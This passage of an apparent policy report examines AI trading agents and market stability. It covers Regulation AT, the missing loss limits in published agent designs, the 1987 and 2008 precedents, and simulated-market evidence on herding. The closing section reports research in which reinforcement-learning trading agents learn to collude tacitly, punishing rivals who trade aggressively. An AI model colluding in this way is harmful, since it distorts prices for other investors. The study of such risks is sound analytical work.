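Giancarlo had the better argument on the choice between a subpoena and a special call. But a subpoena is only useful if the firm has kept the code, and the duty to keep it was much less controversial. MFA, a lobby group for hedge funds, supported a rule on preserving code and tracking changes, though it objected to a "repository". Several critics added that investigators could not explain a trade from the code alone and would also need log files showing what the system had done. The CFTC agreed and added log files to its 2016 revision. Logs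 matter even more for an agent built on a foundation model, since investigators could learn very little from a copy of the model alone.

Giancarlo became head of the CFTC in January 2017, and Regulation AT never reached a final vote. On June 25, 2020, under the next chairman, Heath Tarbert, the commissioners withdrew it by three votes to two. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected new registration requirements, access to code without a subpoena and detailed lists of controls. Tarbert argued that Regulation AT would have frozen the controls of 2015 in place as technology changed, and that exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC did. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, said that exchanges and trading firms already had good reasons to prevent disruptions.

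The replacement was the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), which apply only to exchanges. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and limit disruptions. It must also run its own checks on every electronic order and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The rules and checks need only be "reasonably designed" for their purpose.

Rostin Behnam voted against both the withdrawal and the new principles, complaining that the principles were three sentences long and required nothing new of exchanges. He pointed to the autumn of 2019, when message traffic in Eurodollar futures (contracts on dollar interest rates) reportedly rose tenfold, and thought mandatory limits could have prevented the surge. But the exchange dealt with it by raising penalties and cutting off repeat offenders, so the episode also gives some support to Tarbert's view. Dan Berkovitz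 backed the principles as a limited step but opposed the withdrawal because he thought other parts of Regulation AT were still worth considering.

### Published agent designs lack the usual controls

Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to answer. TradingAgents, the most popular design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

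Wang and Saxena conclude that these designs fall below the standard the law already sets for ordinary algorithms. The designs are research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order to a broker, so this conclusion doesn't mean that anyone has broken the law. The market access rule also puts its duties on brokers, so a customer who connects such an agent to an account still trades through the broker's checks. An EU trading firm that used one of these designs would have to add the missing controls itself. That technical work looks manageable, because a limit on losses or positions is ordinary software. In the study's market simulation, combining such limits with an automatic halt stopped agents from causing crashes.

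### Testing an outside model, and testing it again

A firm can test an agent before use by showing it past or invented market events and recording its orders. One of Wang and Saxena's experiments shows how such a test can mislead. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House that had injured Barack Obama, and US share prices briefly fell. When the researchers showed Google's gemini-3.5-flash the original message, it sold in only 28 percent of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96 percent. The model apparently remembered the event, so a firm that tested it on well-known crashes might believe it was far more cautious than it was.

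Changing the model can matter as much as changing the code. Given the reworded message, DeepSeek's model sold in 99 percent of decisions, while OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna nearly always held, usually because the report needed confirmation. Most of the 15 papers used versions of GPT-4, but the public code for TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default. Under RTS 6, a firm should test again after a change like that, but it can do so only if it knows that the host has changed the model. Developers often offer fixed versions, which helps, but once they retire a version, the firm cannot go back to it, even if it was safer.

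The 2016 version of Regulation AT partly addressed trading firms' reliance on suppliers' software. A firm that could not meet some of the duties on testing or source code itself because it used such software could obtain a certificate that the supplier was meeting them. The firm would have to check that the certificate was accurate, but would not need a full technical audit, and it would have to get a new certificate after every material change. If the CFTC demanded the source code, the trading firm would still be responsible for producing it.

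Suppliers and their customers disliked the idea. Trading Technologies, which sells trading software, said it did not give customers its source code, and AIMA, a hedge fund association, had warned that suppliers would stop serving trading firms if they had to disclose their code. An AI developer would have even less reason to cooperate, since trading is a small part of its business. It would also struggle to certify how its model trades, because that depends on the customer's instructions and data. It could more easily promise advance notice of changes and access to old versions for a fixed period. Even then, the legal duty would rest with the trading firm, and the developer could avoid any obligation by refusing to sign.

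It is also unclear whether a foundation model would have counted as trading code. The CFTC's broad definition excluded the code of general programs, such as Microsoft Excel, that people use to develop algorithms. A model that only helps an engineer write an algorithm resembles Excel, but one that chooses each trade seems much closer to a part of the trading system.

### What a broker can stop without understanding it

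Most of the market access rule applies to trading agents with little change, since its checks apply to the order rather than the reasons for it. A broker can also disconnect an agent. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and a broker that serves agents would need such guidance.

But the rule's checks do little against herding. Suppose 5,000 customers of one broker each own 40 shares in a bank, and their agents all sell after the same false headline. Every order is small, close to the market price and placed without credit, and the orders aren't duplicates because they come from different accounts. All 5,000 could pass the checks, and 200,000 shares would reach the market within minutes. The broker could watch for this pattern and slow the orders, but none of the rule's specific checks requires it to. If the customers were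 spread across several brokers, each broker would see only part of the selling.

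## Crises blamed on shared models in 1987 and 2008

Investors sold together on the same advice long before AI agents existed. In October 1987, many large investors sold on the instructions of similar computer formulas. One small firm in Los Angeles supplied about half of these formulas, by value. In 2007 and 2008, banks and funds around the world lost money on securities that a few credit-rating agencies had called safe. Investigators partly blamed the shared judgement both times. Regulators left the formula suppliers alone after 1987 but wrote detailed rules for the rating agencies after 2008.

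### How portfolio insurance worked

Portfolio insurance let a pension fund own shares while limiting its losses. Investors usually did this by buying put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, but puts were expensive and did not exist for every share. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, worked out how to imitate a put by trading. A computer calculated how much of the fund should be in shares at each level of the market, and the fund sold as prices fell and bought back as they rose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Leland O'Brien's Image Marred in 'Meltdown'* (1987), the two professors and John O'Brien founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates (LOR) in 1981 to sell the idea. After stock index futures began trading in 1982, clients could sell those instead of shares, which was faster and cheaper.

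LOR's formulas came from option pricing theory, but a simpler rule shows how the selling builds up. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and its managers never want it to be worth less than $75 million. They keep its market exposure at four times the gap between its value and that floor. At the start the gap is $25 million, so the whole $100 million can stay exposed. If the market falls 10 percent, the fund is worth $90 million, the gap shrinks to $15 million, and the exposure limit drops to $60 million. The managers therefore sell $30 million of futures against the fund's $90 million of shares.

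| | Value of the fund | Exposure allowed | Futures the fund must now sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 million | $100 million | none |
| Market falls 10 percent | $90 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Falls another 10 percent | $84 million | $36 million | $18 million |
| Falls another 10 percent | $80.4 million | $21.6 million | $10.8 million |

After three falls the fund has lost $19.6 million, while an uninsured fund would have lost $27.1 million. But the rule only works if the fund can sell at each step, close to the last price. S&P 500 futures fell 29 percent on October 19, 1987. If prices fell that far before the fund could sell anything, it would be worth $71 million, below its floor.

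Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, acknowledged that the crash had undermined two conditions portfolio insurance needs, low trading costs and prices that move without jumps. He wrote that most programmes still delivered their promised minimum, though many did worse than expected. San Diego Gas & Electric told the Los Angeles Times that its pension fund had lost 17 to 20 percent under an LOR programme meant to limit losses to 5 percent.

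LOR managed $6 billion itself and leased its system to firms that managed another $24 billion. Together that was about half of an industry estimated at $61 billion, in which J.P. Morgan and Chase Manhattan also sold their own systems. The leasing business resembles an AI developer providing a model to a firm that builds trading agents on it, since LOR supplied the method and the customer placed the trades. Customers could also override the system, as the Auto Club of Southern California did on October 19, when LOR's computer sent a very large sell signal and the club waited to sell at better prices later in the week.

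### How much of the selling it explains

The most detailed account comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission. It traced the start of the fall to a bad trade figure and a tax bill that hurt the shares of takeover targets. By the close on Friday, October 16, the market was down about 10 percent. Under a typical portfolio insurance formula, a fall of that size meant selling more than 20 percent of the portfolio. With at least $60 billion insured, that came to $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion, which left at least $8 billion to sell going into Monday. Other traders understood the formulas well enough to expect these sales, so they could sell first and hope to buy back at lower prices.

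On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40 percent of the day's futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. On the New York Stock Exchange, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of total sales of about $21 billion. As in 2010, arbitrageurs transmitted the selling pressure from futures to shares. The Brady Commission estimated that the insurers' formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode, far more than the insurers could carry out.

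The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) called the idea that this selling fed on itself "perhaps the most widely held view" of the crash. The money manager Bruce Jacobs went further, arguing that LOR and its competitors had caused the crash and had also helped to inflate share prices beforehand, as Burr reported in *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance*.

Others disputed that portfolio insurance caused the crash. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, records that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange accepted that it had added significantly to futures selling, but considered it one source among many and too small to explain the crash. The acting chairman of the CFTC told Congress that trading records did not fit the theory of a self-feeding spiral. Leland called the idea that his firm had caused the collapse "preposterous".

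The economist Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, argued that many of the funds using portfolio insurance might have sold without it, because funds had long cut their losses by rule of thumb. In his survey just after the crash, only 5.5 percent of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 percent had some policy of selling after losses. He thought 1987 was different because investors already had a crash in mind. About half of the institutions and a third of the individuals said they had thought or talked about 1929 in the few days before the crash.

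The same objection could apply to an AI-driven crash, since a rule on the model would change little if agents only do what their owners would have done by hand. But Shiller's percentages are based on the number of institutions, not the amount of money, and a single portfolio insurer sold $1.7 billion of shares and futures on October 19. Portfolio insurance very probably made the fall in futures faster and deeper. The evidence that it caused the crash is much weaker, and London's stock market was already down 10 percent by midday on the 19th, before New York opened.

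The official verdicts also depended on which institution gave them. *Market Reform Ends Up as Only a Minor Tuneup*, published in the Los Angeles Times a year after the 1987 crash, reported that the SEC thought index futures had worsened the crash and the New York Stock Exchange blamed them for encouraging speculation. The CFTC and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the two bodies responsible for futures, thought the contracts had not made the crash worse. After an AI-driven crash, agencies might well disagree in the same way about whether the model, the broker or the market was at fault.

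### A response that left the vendors alone

The Brady Commission wanted one agency, preferably the Federal Reserve, to coordinate the rules that affected shares, futures and options together. It also called for unified clearing, consistent down payments on shares and futures, better trading records, and circuit breakers. The circuit breakers were partly a response to portfolio insurance, which funds had adopted because they believed they could always sell. The commission called this belief an "illusion of liquidity". Once everyone knew that trading might stop, funds would find it harder to believe in a strategy that relied on constant selling. The commission came no closer than this to regulating portfolio insurance itself.

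In March 1988 President Reagan asked the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC to form a Working Group on Financial Markets (Reagan Library, 1988). In May the group proposed halting trading in shares, options and index futures together, for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, or about 12 and 20 percent at the time, according to a later staff report (Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998). The exchanges adopted these halts in October 1988, and regulators have since revised the triggers. The SEC (1988) justified planned halts on the grounds that institutional trading was large enough to make the whole market volatile.

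The other changes followed the same pattern. Exchanges bought more computer capacity and made their market makers hold more capital. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange raised the down payment on S&P 500 futures from about 7 to 15 percent of a contract's value, at least temporarily. The New York Stock Exchange barred computerised basket trades from its automated order system on volatile days. A bill by Representative Edward Markey to give the SEC authority over index futures stalled, and the Working Group rejected curbs on computerised trading. None of the reforms the Los Angeles Times listed put a duty on the firms that designed or leased portfolio insurance. Twelve years later, *Financial Regulatory Coordination*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that every issue on the Working Group's official list from the crash had been either discussed by the group or addressed by the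 SEC, the CFTC or the exchanges.

They did so even though a rule on the vendors would have extended regulation only slightly, since LOR managed money for clients, a business the SEC already regulated. But the low public cost reduced the pressure to go further. The Federal Reserve promised to provide liquidity, pushed short-term interest rates down and urged banks to keep lending to securities firms. Carlson cites a report that Citicorp's loans to such firms reached $1.4 billion on October 20, compared with a normal level of $200 million to $400 million, after a call from the president of the New York Fed. No clearing house defaulted. Some of LOR's clients also penalised it themselves, by suspending their programmes or saying they would not use the method again.

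### Credit ratings as a shared model

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three largest agencies, grade bonds on a scale that runs down from triple-A. Before 2008 they also rated huge numbers of securities made from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and divide the payments into slices. Investors in the top slice were paid first, so they lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. Banks then pooled the riskier slices from many deals and divided them again, into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that about 80 percent of these CDO slices received a triple-A rating, although the slices pooled to make them mostly had much lower ratings.

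The top rating depended on an assumption about correlation, or how much loans tend to default together. Suppose two loans each have a 10 percent chance of default, and the safe slice loses money only if both default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If one default raises the chance of the other to 50 percent, it is 5 percent. If the loans always default together, it is 10 percent, the same as for either loan alone.

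The agencies' models differed in detail, but they relied on data from decades when US house prices had not fallen nationwide. They therefore assumed far too little correlation between defaults in different states, such as Florida and Nevada. Banks could also run S&P's CDO software themselves and adjust a deal until it just passed. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, in *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (2009), found that the deals built this way were strikingly uniform. An error in one model could therefore affect how the securities were designed as well as how they were rated.

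Regulation made the ratings hard to ignore. Since 1975 the SEC had used them to decide how much capital brokers needed, and other rules used them to limit what money market funds could buy. Under American bank rules from 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of triple-A securities made from such loans. When an agency cut a rating, many holders had to find more capital or sell, all at the same time.

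On July 10, 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. In October it downgraded another 2,506. The Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. On September 15, 2008, all three agencies also downgraded the insurer AIG, and its contracts then required it to hand over billions of dollars in extra collateral. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

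Ratings were one of several causes. Lenders also made bad loans, and banks borrowed too much. One member of the commission, Peter Wallison, dissented and mainly blamed federal housing policy. But few people disputed that the ratings had been badly wrong, whereas the role of portfolio insurance in 1987 has remained controversial.

### Rules that reached the supplier

The SEC already had some authority over rating agencies. They had rated the energy company Enron a safe investment until days before it went bankrupt in 2001, and Congress responded in 2006 with a law that put registered agencies under SEC supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended that supervision considerably, creating an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to examine every registered agency each year. Agencies must keep sales staff out of rating decisions, publish their record of accuracy and tell users about significant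 changes to their methods. The SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency persistently fails to rate them accurately.

Another section of the act aimed directly to reduce users' shared reliance on credit ratings, by ordering federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their own rules and find other standards. This measure has no obvious counterpart for 1987, since no regulation had ever required pension funds to buy portfolio insurance.

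One provision of the act failed almost at once. It removed an exemption that had protected the rating agencies from a form of legal liability when companies printed ratings in documents for investors. The agencies refused to let companies print them. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some public sales of asset-backed securities, so those sales could not go ahead. In July 2010, within days of the act becoming law, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and they later extended the permission indefinitely. A supplier that the market cannot do without has a good chance of winning such a dispute, and software suppliers threatened a similar refusal over Regulation AT.

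The European Union adopted its own regulation in 2009, requiring credit rating agencies to register and manage conflicts of interest. In July 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, took over supervising them from national authorities. It can inspect agencies, fine them and withdraw their registration. A 2013 amendment let investors sue an agency that breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence, and required agencies to consult publicly before significantly changing their rating methods.

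American law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them, and the EU regulation contains a similar ban, so neither system lets the regulator choose the model. The duties concern how a rating agency is run, what it discloses and how it handles changes. Companies that sell bonds still pay for most ratings, and the same three agencies still issue more than 90% of US ratings.

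### How a foundation model compares

| | Portfolio insurance, 1987 | Credit ratings, 2008 | Foundation model behind trading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cost | Emergency liquidity, no clearing house default | Large rescues and a deep recession | Small after a flash crash, large if banks fail |
| Could firms avoid the supplier? | Yes | Often not, because rules relied on ratings | Yes in law, but the choice of suppliers is short |
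| Visible conflict of interest | Fees from the investors it advised | Fees from the sellers of the bonds it judged | Fees from users |
| Main customers | Investors | Financial firms and borrowers | Every industry |
| New rules for the supplier | None | Registration, inspection and disclosure | Open |

Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the first three rows all point the same way. The size of the loss probably explains much of the difference in response. Congress authorised $700 billion for rescues in 2008, and the United States lost more than eight million jobs. A statute on rating agencies was easy to pass in that climate, while the public anger behind the Markey bill of 1988 faded within a year. An AI-driven flash crash that reversed the same afternoon would cause losses similar to those of 1987, or smaller.

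Reliance on a foundation model is closer to reliance on portfolio insurance than on credit ratings, because no rule obliges a fund to use one. A fund can also switch suppliers or ignore the output, as the Auto Club did. This could change if regulators repeated the mistake they made with ratings, by treating certain models as approved or giving firms lighter requirements for using them.

AI developers also have a weaker conflict of interest than the rating agencies did. Companies that sold mortgage securities could choose whichever agency gave the better grade, and SEC examiners found a message in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". An AI developer normally earns the same fee whether an agent buys or sells. It would have a clearer conflict if a company paid to have its shares recommended, or if agents traded the developer's own shares. Without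 such a conflict, critics would find it harder to present a crash as misconduct by the developer, and might have to argue that the developer had been careless.

Trading agents are also harder to investigate than either precedent. The Brady Commission could estimate how much selling was still to come because the formulas set how much to sell for each fall in the market. No such calculation exists for thousands of agents with different instructions and memories, even if they share a model. But that variety might stop them from selling together.

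Foundation model developers differ most from LOR and the rating agencies in their customers. LOR and the agencies worked almost entirely for people who issue, hold or trade financial assets, so a financial regulator could supervise the whole company without interfering in other industries. A foundation model developer has customers in every industry, and American financial regulators have limited power to designate it for supervision. But some of the duties placed on rating agencies could apply only to the financial use of a model. The most promising is the EU's rule on consulting before a major change of method. Applied to updates of a shared model, it would give banks time to test the new version, and the developer could still release it to everyone else.

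## Whether AI trading agents sell together: evidence from simulated markets

The main fear about trading agents is that many will sell at once because they share a model, much as portfolio insurers sold on similar formulas in 1987. Nobody has yet tested this in a live market. Researchers have instead tested language models in laboratory experiments and built simulated markets in which agents trade with each other. The results can look contradictory because most of the experiments test different causes of joint selling, and the remedy depends on the cause.

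### The arithmetic of herding

Imagine N traders who each place an order in the same minute, some to buy and some to sell. The orders have a standard deviation of s, which is roughly the size of a typical order. The correlation between any two traders is r. It is 0 if one trader's order gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if the two always trade alike. Purchases and sales partly cancel out, and the net total has a standard deviation of

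s × √(N + N(N − 1)r)

The first N under the root comes from individual traders, and the rest comes from pairs of traders. A group of 1,000 traders contains 999,000 pairs, counting each pair in both directions, so even a weak correlation can make the pairs' contribution larger than that of the individual traders. For 1,000 traders with a typical order of 100 shares, the formula gives these results.

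| Correlation r | Typical net order | Equivalent number of independent traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 shares (32s) | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,500 shares (105s) | 91 |
| 0.1 | 31,800 shares (318s) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 70,700 shares (707s) | 2 |
| 1 | 100,000 shares (1,000s) | 1 |

The last column gives the number of independent traders, with proportionally larger orders, who would cause the same swings. A thousand traders with a correlation of 0.1 cause the same swings as ten of these independent traders. Adding traders doesn't reduce the effect of correlation. Increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 roughly triples the typical net order if they trade independently, but increases it tenfold at a correlation of 0.1.

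Correlated trading is dangerous only when the agents make the same mistake. If a share trades well below its value and every agent notices, they all buy and the price recovers sooner. Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, points out that this argument assumes traders' errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model, or learned from similar data, may make similar errors.

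### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how much models from different companies make the same errors. They gave seven language models 64 invented market situations, which varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Buying a stock worth $120 when it trades at $100 is a sensible response to the gap, so the researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap and subtracted that response. They then compared the models' remaining tendencies to buy or sell across all 21 pairs.

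The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, with capability measured by two general tests unrelated to trading. Whether two models came from the same developer made no detectable difference. Ross and colleagues also calculated that even a very large mixture of models would have about half the variance of a single model, because the shared part of the error never averages out.

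This counts against adding suppliers as a solution to model monoculture, but the evidence is thin. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and just a few pairs match models from the same company, so the test could easily have missed an effect of the developer. The most capable model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. If the trend continued, the models of late 2026 are more alike than those in the study, though the study can't confirm that.

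In a second experiment, agents running on a single model traded a stock alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The stock's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the session and fell to $90 after two thirds. As the proportion of AI agents rose, the price followed the true value more closely, so agreement between the agents made this market steadier.

The researchers then gave every agent the same eight pieces of market commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under ordinary mixed commentary, but only 54 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's orders and 42 percent of Sonnet's did so under the false commentary.

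That condition was extreme, because real news is rarely unanimous for a hundred rounds. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily models follow instructions. Each market contained only one kind of model, so the experiment could not show whether a mix of models would have resisted better.

### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

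Wang and Saxena, who also examined published agent designs, used individual model decisions to simulate a market event. They first asked three models (OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash) what they would do with 300 shares in 108 situations. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

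Without the report, the models behaved very differently. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100 a share, running each setting 50 times. Value traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. Each AI agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities measured in the first step. Any fall of 5 percent or more counted as a flash crash.

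| DeepSeek agents in the market | Runs in which the false report caused a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 percent |
| 150 | 30 percent |
| 200 | 92 percent |
| 300 or more | 100 percent |

The timing of the sales mattered more than their size. In the same market, an ordinary sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 percent. After the false report, 400 agents holding a total of 120,000 shares lowered the price by almost 10 percent, because all their orders arrived within four minutes and the value traders could not buy fast enough.

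Agents could also make an ordinary fall worse without any false news. A large outside sale alone lowered the price by 9.2 percent, about as far as it fell in May 2010. When 400 DeepSeek agents were added, the price fell 17.3 percent because they sold as their losses grew. Luna's agents had no effect on the fall.

The price bands introduced after 2010 did not help with the false report. In 300 simulated runs with 200 or 400 agents, they never paused trading. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, slowly enough for the band to move down with the price. This weakens the claim that existing circuit breakers would handle a crash caused by AI agents. Circuit breakers would stop agents that sell within seconds, but agents that take a few minutes to think could cause a deep fall without reaching the limit. The bands did more against the outside sale, where they reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek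 agents from 17.3 to 12.9 percent.

Mixing the three models barely helped prevent crashes after the false report. With 200 agents split between them, the market still crashed in 92 percent of runs, because all three models sell on that kind of news. Mixing did help when agents were reacting to prices, because the third of agents running Luna did not sell. Varying the agents' schedules helped more. When each agent had its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs. But 600 agents still crashed it in 97 percent, so varying the schedules only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash.

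These numbers are for a thinly traded share. In deeper simulated markets, the number of agents needed for a crash rose roughly in proportion to the depth. A market five times as deep crashed reliably with 1,500 agents, about 1 percent of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. That comparison assumes that all 1,500 agents hold the same share and react as a single model would. Real customers hold different shares and give their agents different instructions. In the simulation, giving the agents five investor personalities cut the crash rate with 200 agents to 4 percent, but with 400 agents the market still crashed every time.

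### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

An agent that manages someone's savings usually combines a model's assessments of shares with automatic risk rules, which can force a sale regardless of those assessments. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, separated the two in a simulation of AI-managed wealth, using the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. The simulated agents are sets of rules, not language models, but Kohli took the correlation between their assessments from studies of real models, including the one by Ross and colleagues.

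Half of the agents use a volatility target and sell some of a client's shares when prices become more turbulent. For example, a client with 60 percent in shares might have a target of 12 percent a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility doubles to 24 percent, the agent cuts the client's shares to 30 percent. Three in ten agents use a loss rule and halve a client's exposure once the portfolio is more than 15 percent below its peak. Both rules make sense for one client, but the agents all estimate volatility in the same way from the same prices, so many of them sell on the same day.

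Kohli found that spreading clients evenly across ten model suppliers made no measurable difference to the severity of crashes. Kohli measured the five-day market fall that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1 percent of cases, which was 1.4 percent when agents managed 5 percent of the market. A wider choice of models would be expected to make crashes milder, because one company accounted for about 80 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. At that concentration, the agents' views were equivalent to those of only about two independent investors, however many clients they served.

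Changing the selling rules made a large one.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst-case market fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers instead of one dominant supplier | None measurable |
| Different triggers for different clients | 52 percent smaller |
| Sales spread over five days | 24 percent smaller |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading in stressed markets | 35 percent smaller |
| The last three together | 63 percent smaller |

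This is because agents trading on opinions mostly move money from one share to another. If every agent prefers Microsoft to Exxon, Microsoft rises and Exxon falls, but little money leaves the stock market. Agents following a volatility rule sell both. Shared opinions did cause crowding in individual shares, which could still mean losses for anyone who owned them.

The supplier mattered much more when Kohli gave the agents a false pessimistic signal for five days. The market fell by 1.05 percent when the error affected only the dominant supplier, which supplied 80 percent of the agents, and by 0.19 percent when it affected one of ten equal suppliers. But when every supplier made the same error, the market fell by about 1.2 percent whether there was one dominant supplier or ten equal ones.

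Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing a tenth of the market. In early 2020, the 20 shares actually lost 39.7 percent, and the agents would have added 8.6 percentage points to that loss. The three changes to the selling rules together reduced the added loss to 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the low point was no worse.

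These results depend on the simulation's design in two ways. The agents' opinions are mainly about which shares to prefer, which largely explains why a shared opinion rarely causes a general sell-off. Language models that read the same frightening news might instead leave the market altogether. The simulation also has no traders who try to profit from the agents' sales. Such traders could soften a fall by buying, or deepen it by selling first, as some did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987.

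### Why the Federal Reserve's agents herded less than people

The best-known evidence against AI herding comes from two Federal Reserve System economists, Hansen and Lee (2025). In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset, but replaced the professionals with four language models: two versions of Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

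The asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and also sees what earlier traders did. Hansen and Lee say a trader herds only if it ignores its private hint and copies the majority, which is a narrower definition than most of the debate about AI uses. Two agents that sell because they read the same news are not herding by this definition.

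The models followed their own hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. When the models ignored a hint, they always traded against the majority.

Some of this independence was a mistake. In one round of the version where traders didn't know whether the asset's value had changed, the price was 62 and the earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one, so it planned to buy on the first and sell on the second. It had ignored the other traders' purchases, which were also evidence of the asset's value. A correct calculation gives 96 with a good hint and 83 with a bad one. Both are above the price, so a trader seeking profit should have bought either way.

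In a later version of the work, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that AI agents followed the crowd in 47 percent of decisions when told how to make the most profitable choice, and in none without that guidance. The professionals had done so in about 6 percent. A financial firm would probably tune its agents for profit in a similar way, and newer models may get the calculation right without help. The original result is therefore weak evidence of how well-designed agents would behave in 2026.

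Another variation exposed a bias that the models had picked up from people. When green stood for good news and red for bad news, the models followed their hints 99 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 51 percent, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what their hints implied. This bias is harmless in a laboratory, but models trained on the same human writing may share others that nobody has found.

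The experiment also leaves out shared information, the main cause of the crashes in Wang and Saxena's market. In the laboratory each trader's hint is private, so agents that trust their own information act differently. In a real market thousands of agents may read the same headline, and if each trusts it, they all sell. The two studies are therefore compatible, although people often quote the experiment as evidence that AI will calm markets.

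Other experiments have had mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of market in which people reliably create bubbles and crashes, and found that most language models kept prices close to the asset's true value. The models' final results were also more alike than people's, which helps keep prices accurate as long as the models are right. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran six agents at a time through fifty rounds of another classic market experiment and found wide differences between models. It suggests that earlier experiments may have been calm because they tested too narrow a range of agents. Ren and colleagues mention another study in which models largely copied whatever analyst's rating appeared in the documents they read, even a fake one. It is not known which of these habits would dominate in a live market.

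*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that agents can come to act alike by interacting, even if they run on different AI models. If so, variety among suppliers would not be enough to prevent this, and agents would also need some independence in the environments where they interact.

### Collusion without communication

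Trading agents could harm a market by coordinating their trades without anyone telling them to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which agents have private information about an asset's value. The agents use reinforcement learning, so they try out actions and repeat those that earn more. If they compete, each trades heavily on this information, the price quickly reflects it, and profits shrink. If they all hold back, the price adjusts more slowly and they all earn more.

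The agents learned to hold back without exchanging messages or being programmed to cooperate. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens.

The first resembles a cartel that punishes cheats. An agent cannot see the others' orders, but it can see the price. An unusually large move suggests that another agent has traded too aggressively, so the agents respond by trading aggressively for a while, which costs everyone money. The threat of this response discourages cheating. It works only if prices are informative enough for the agents to detect cheating, but not so efficient that trading cautiously gains them nothing.

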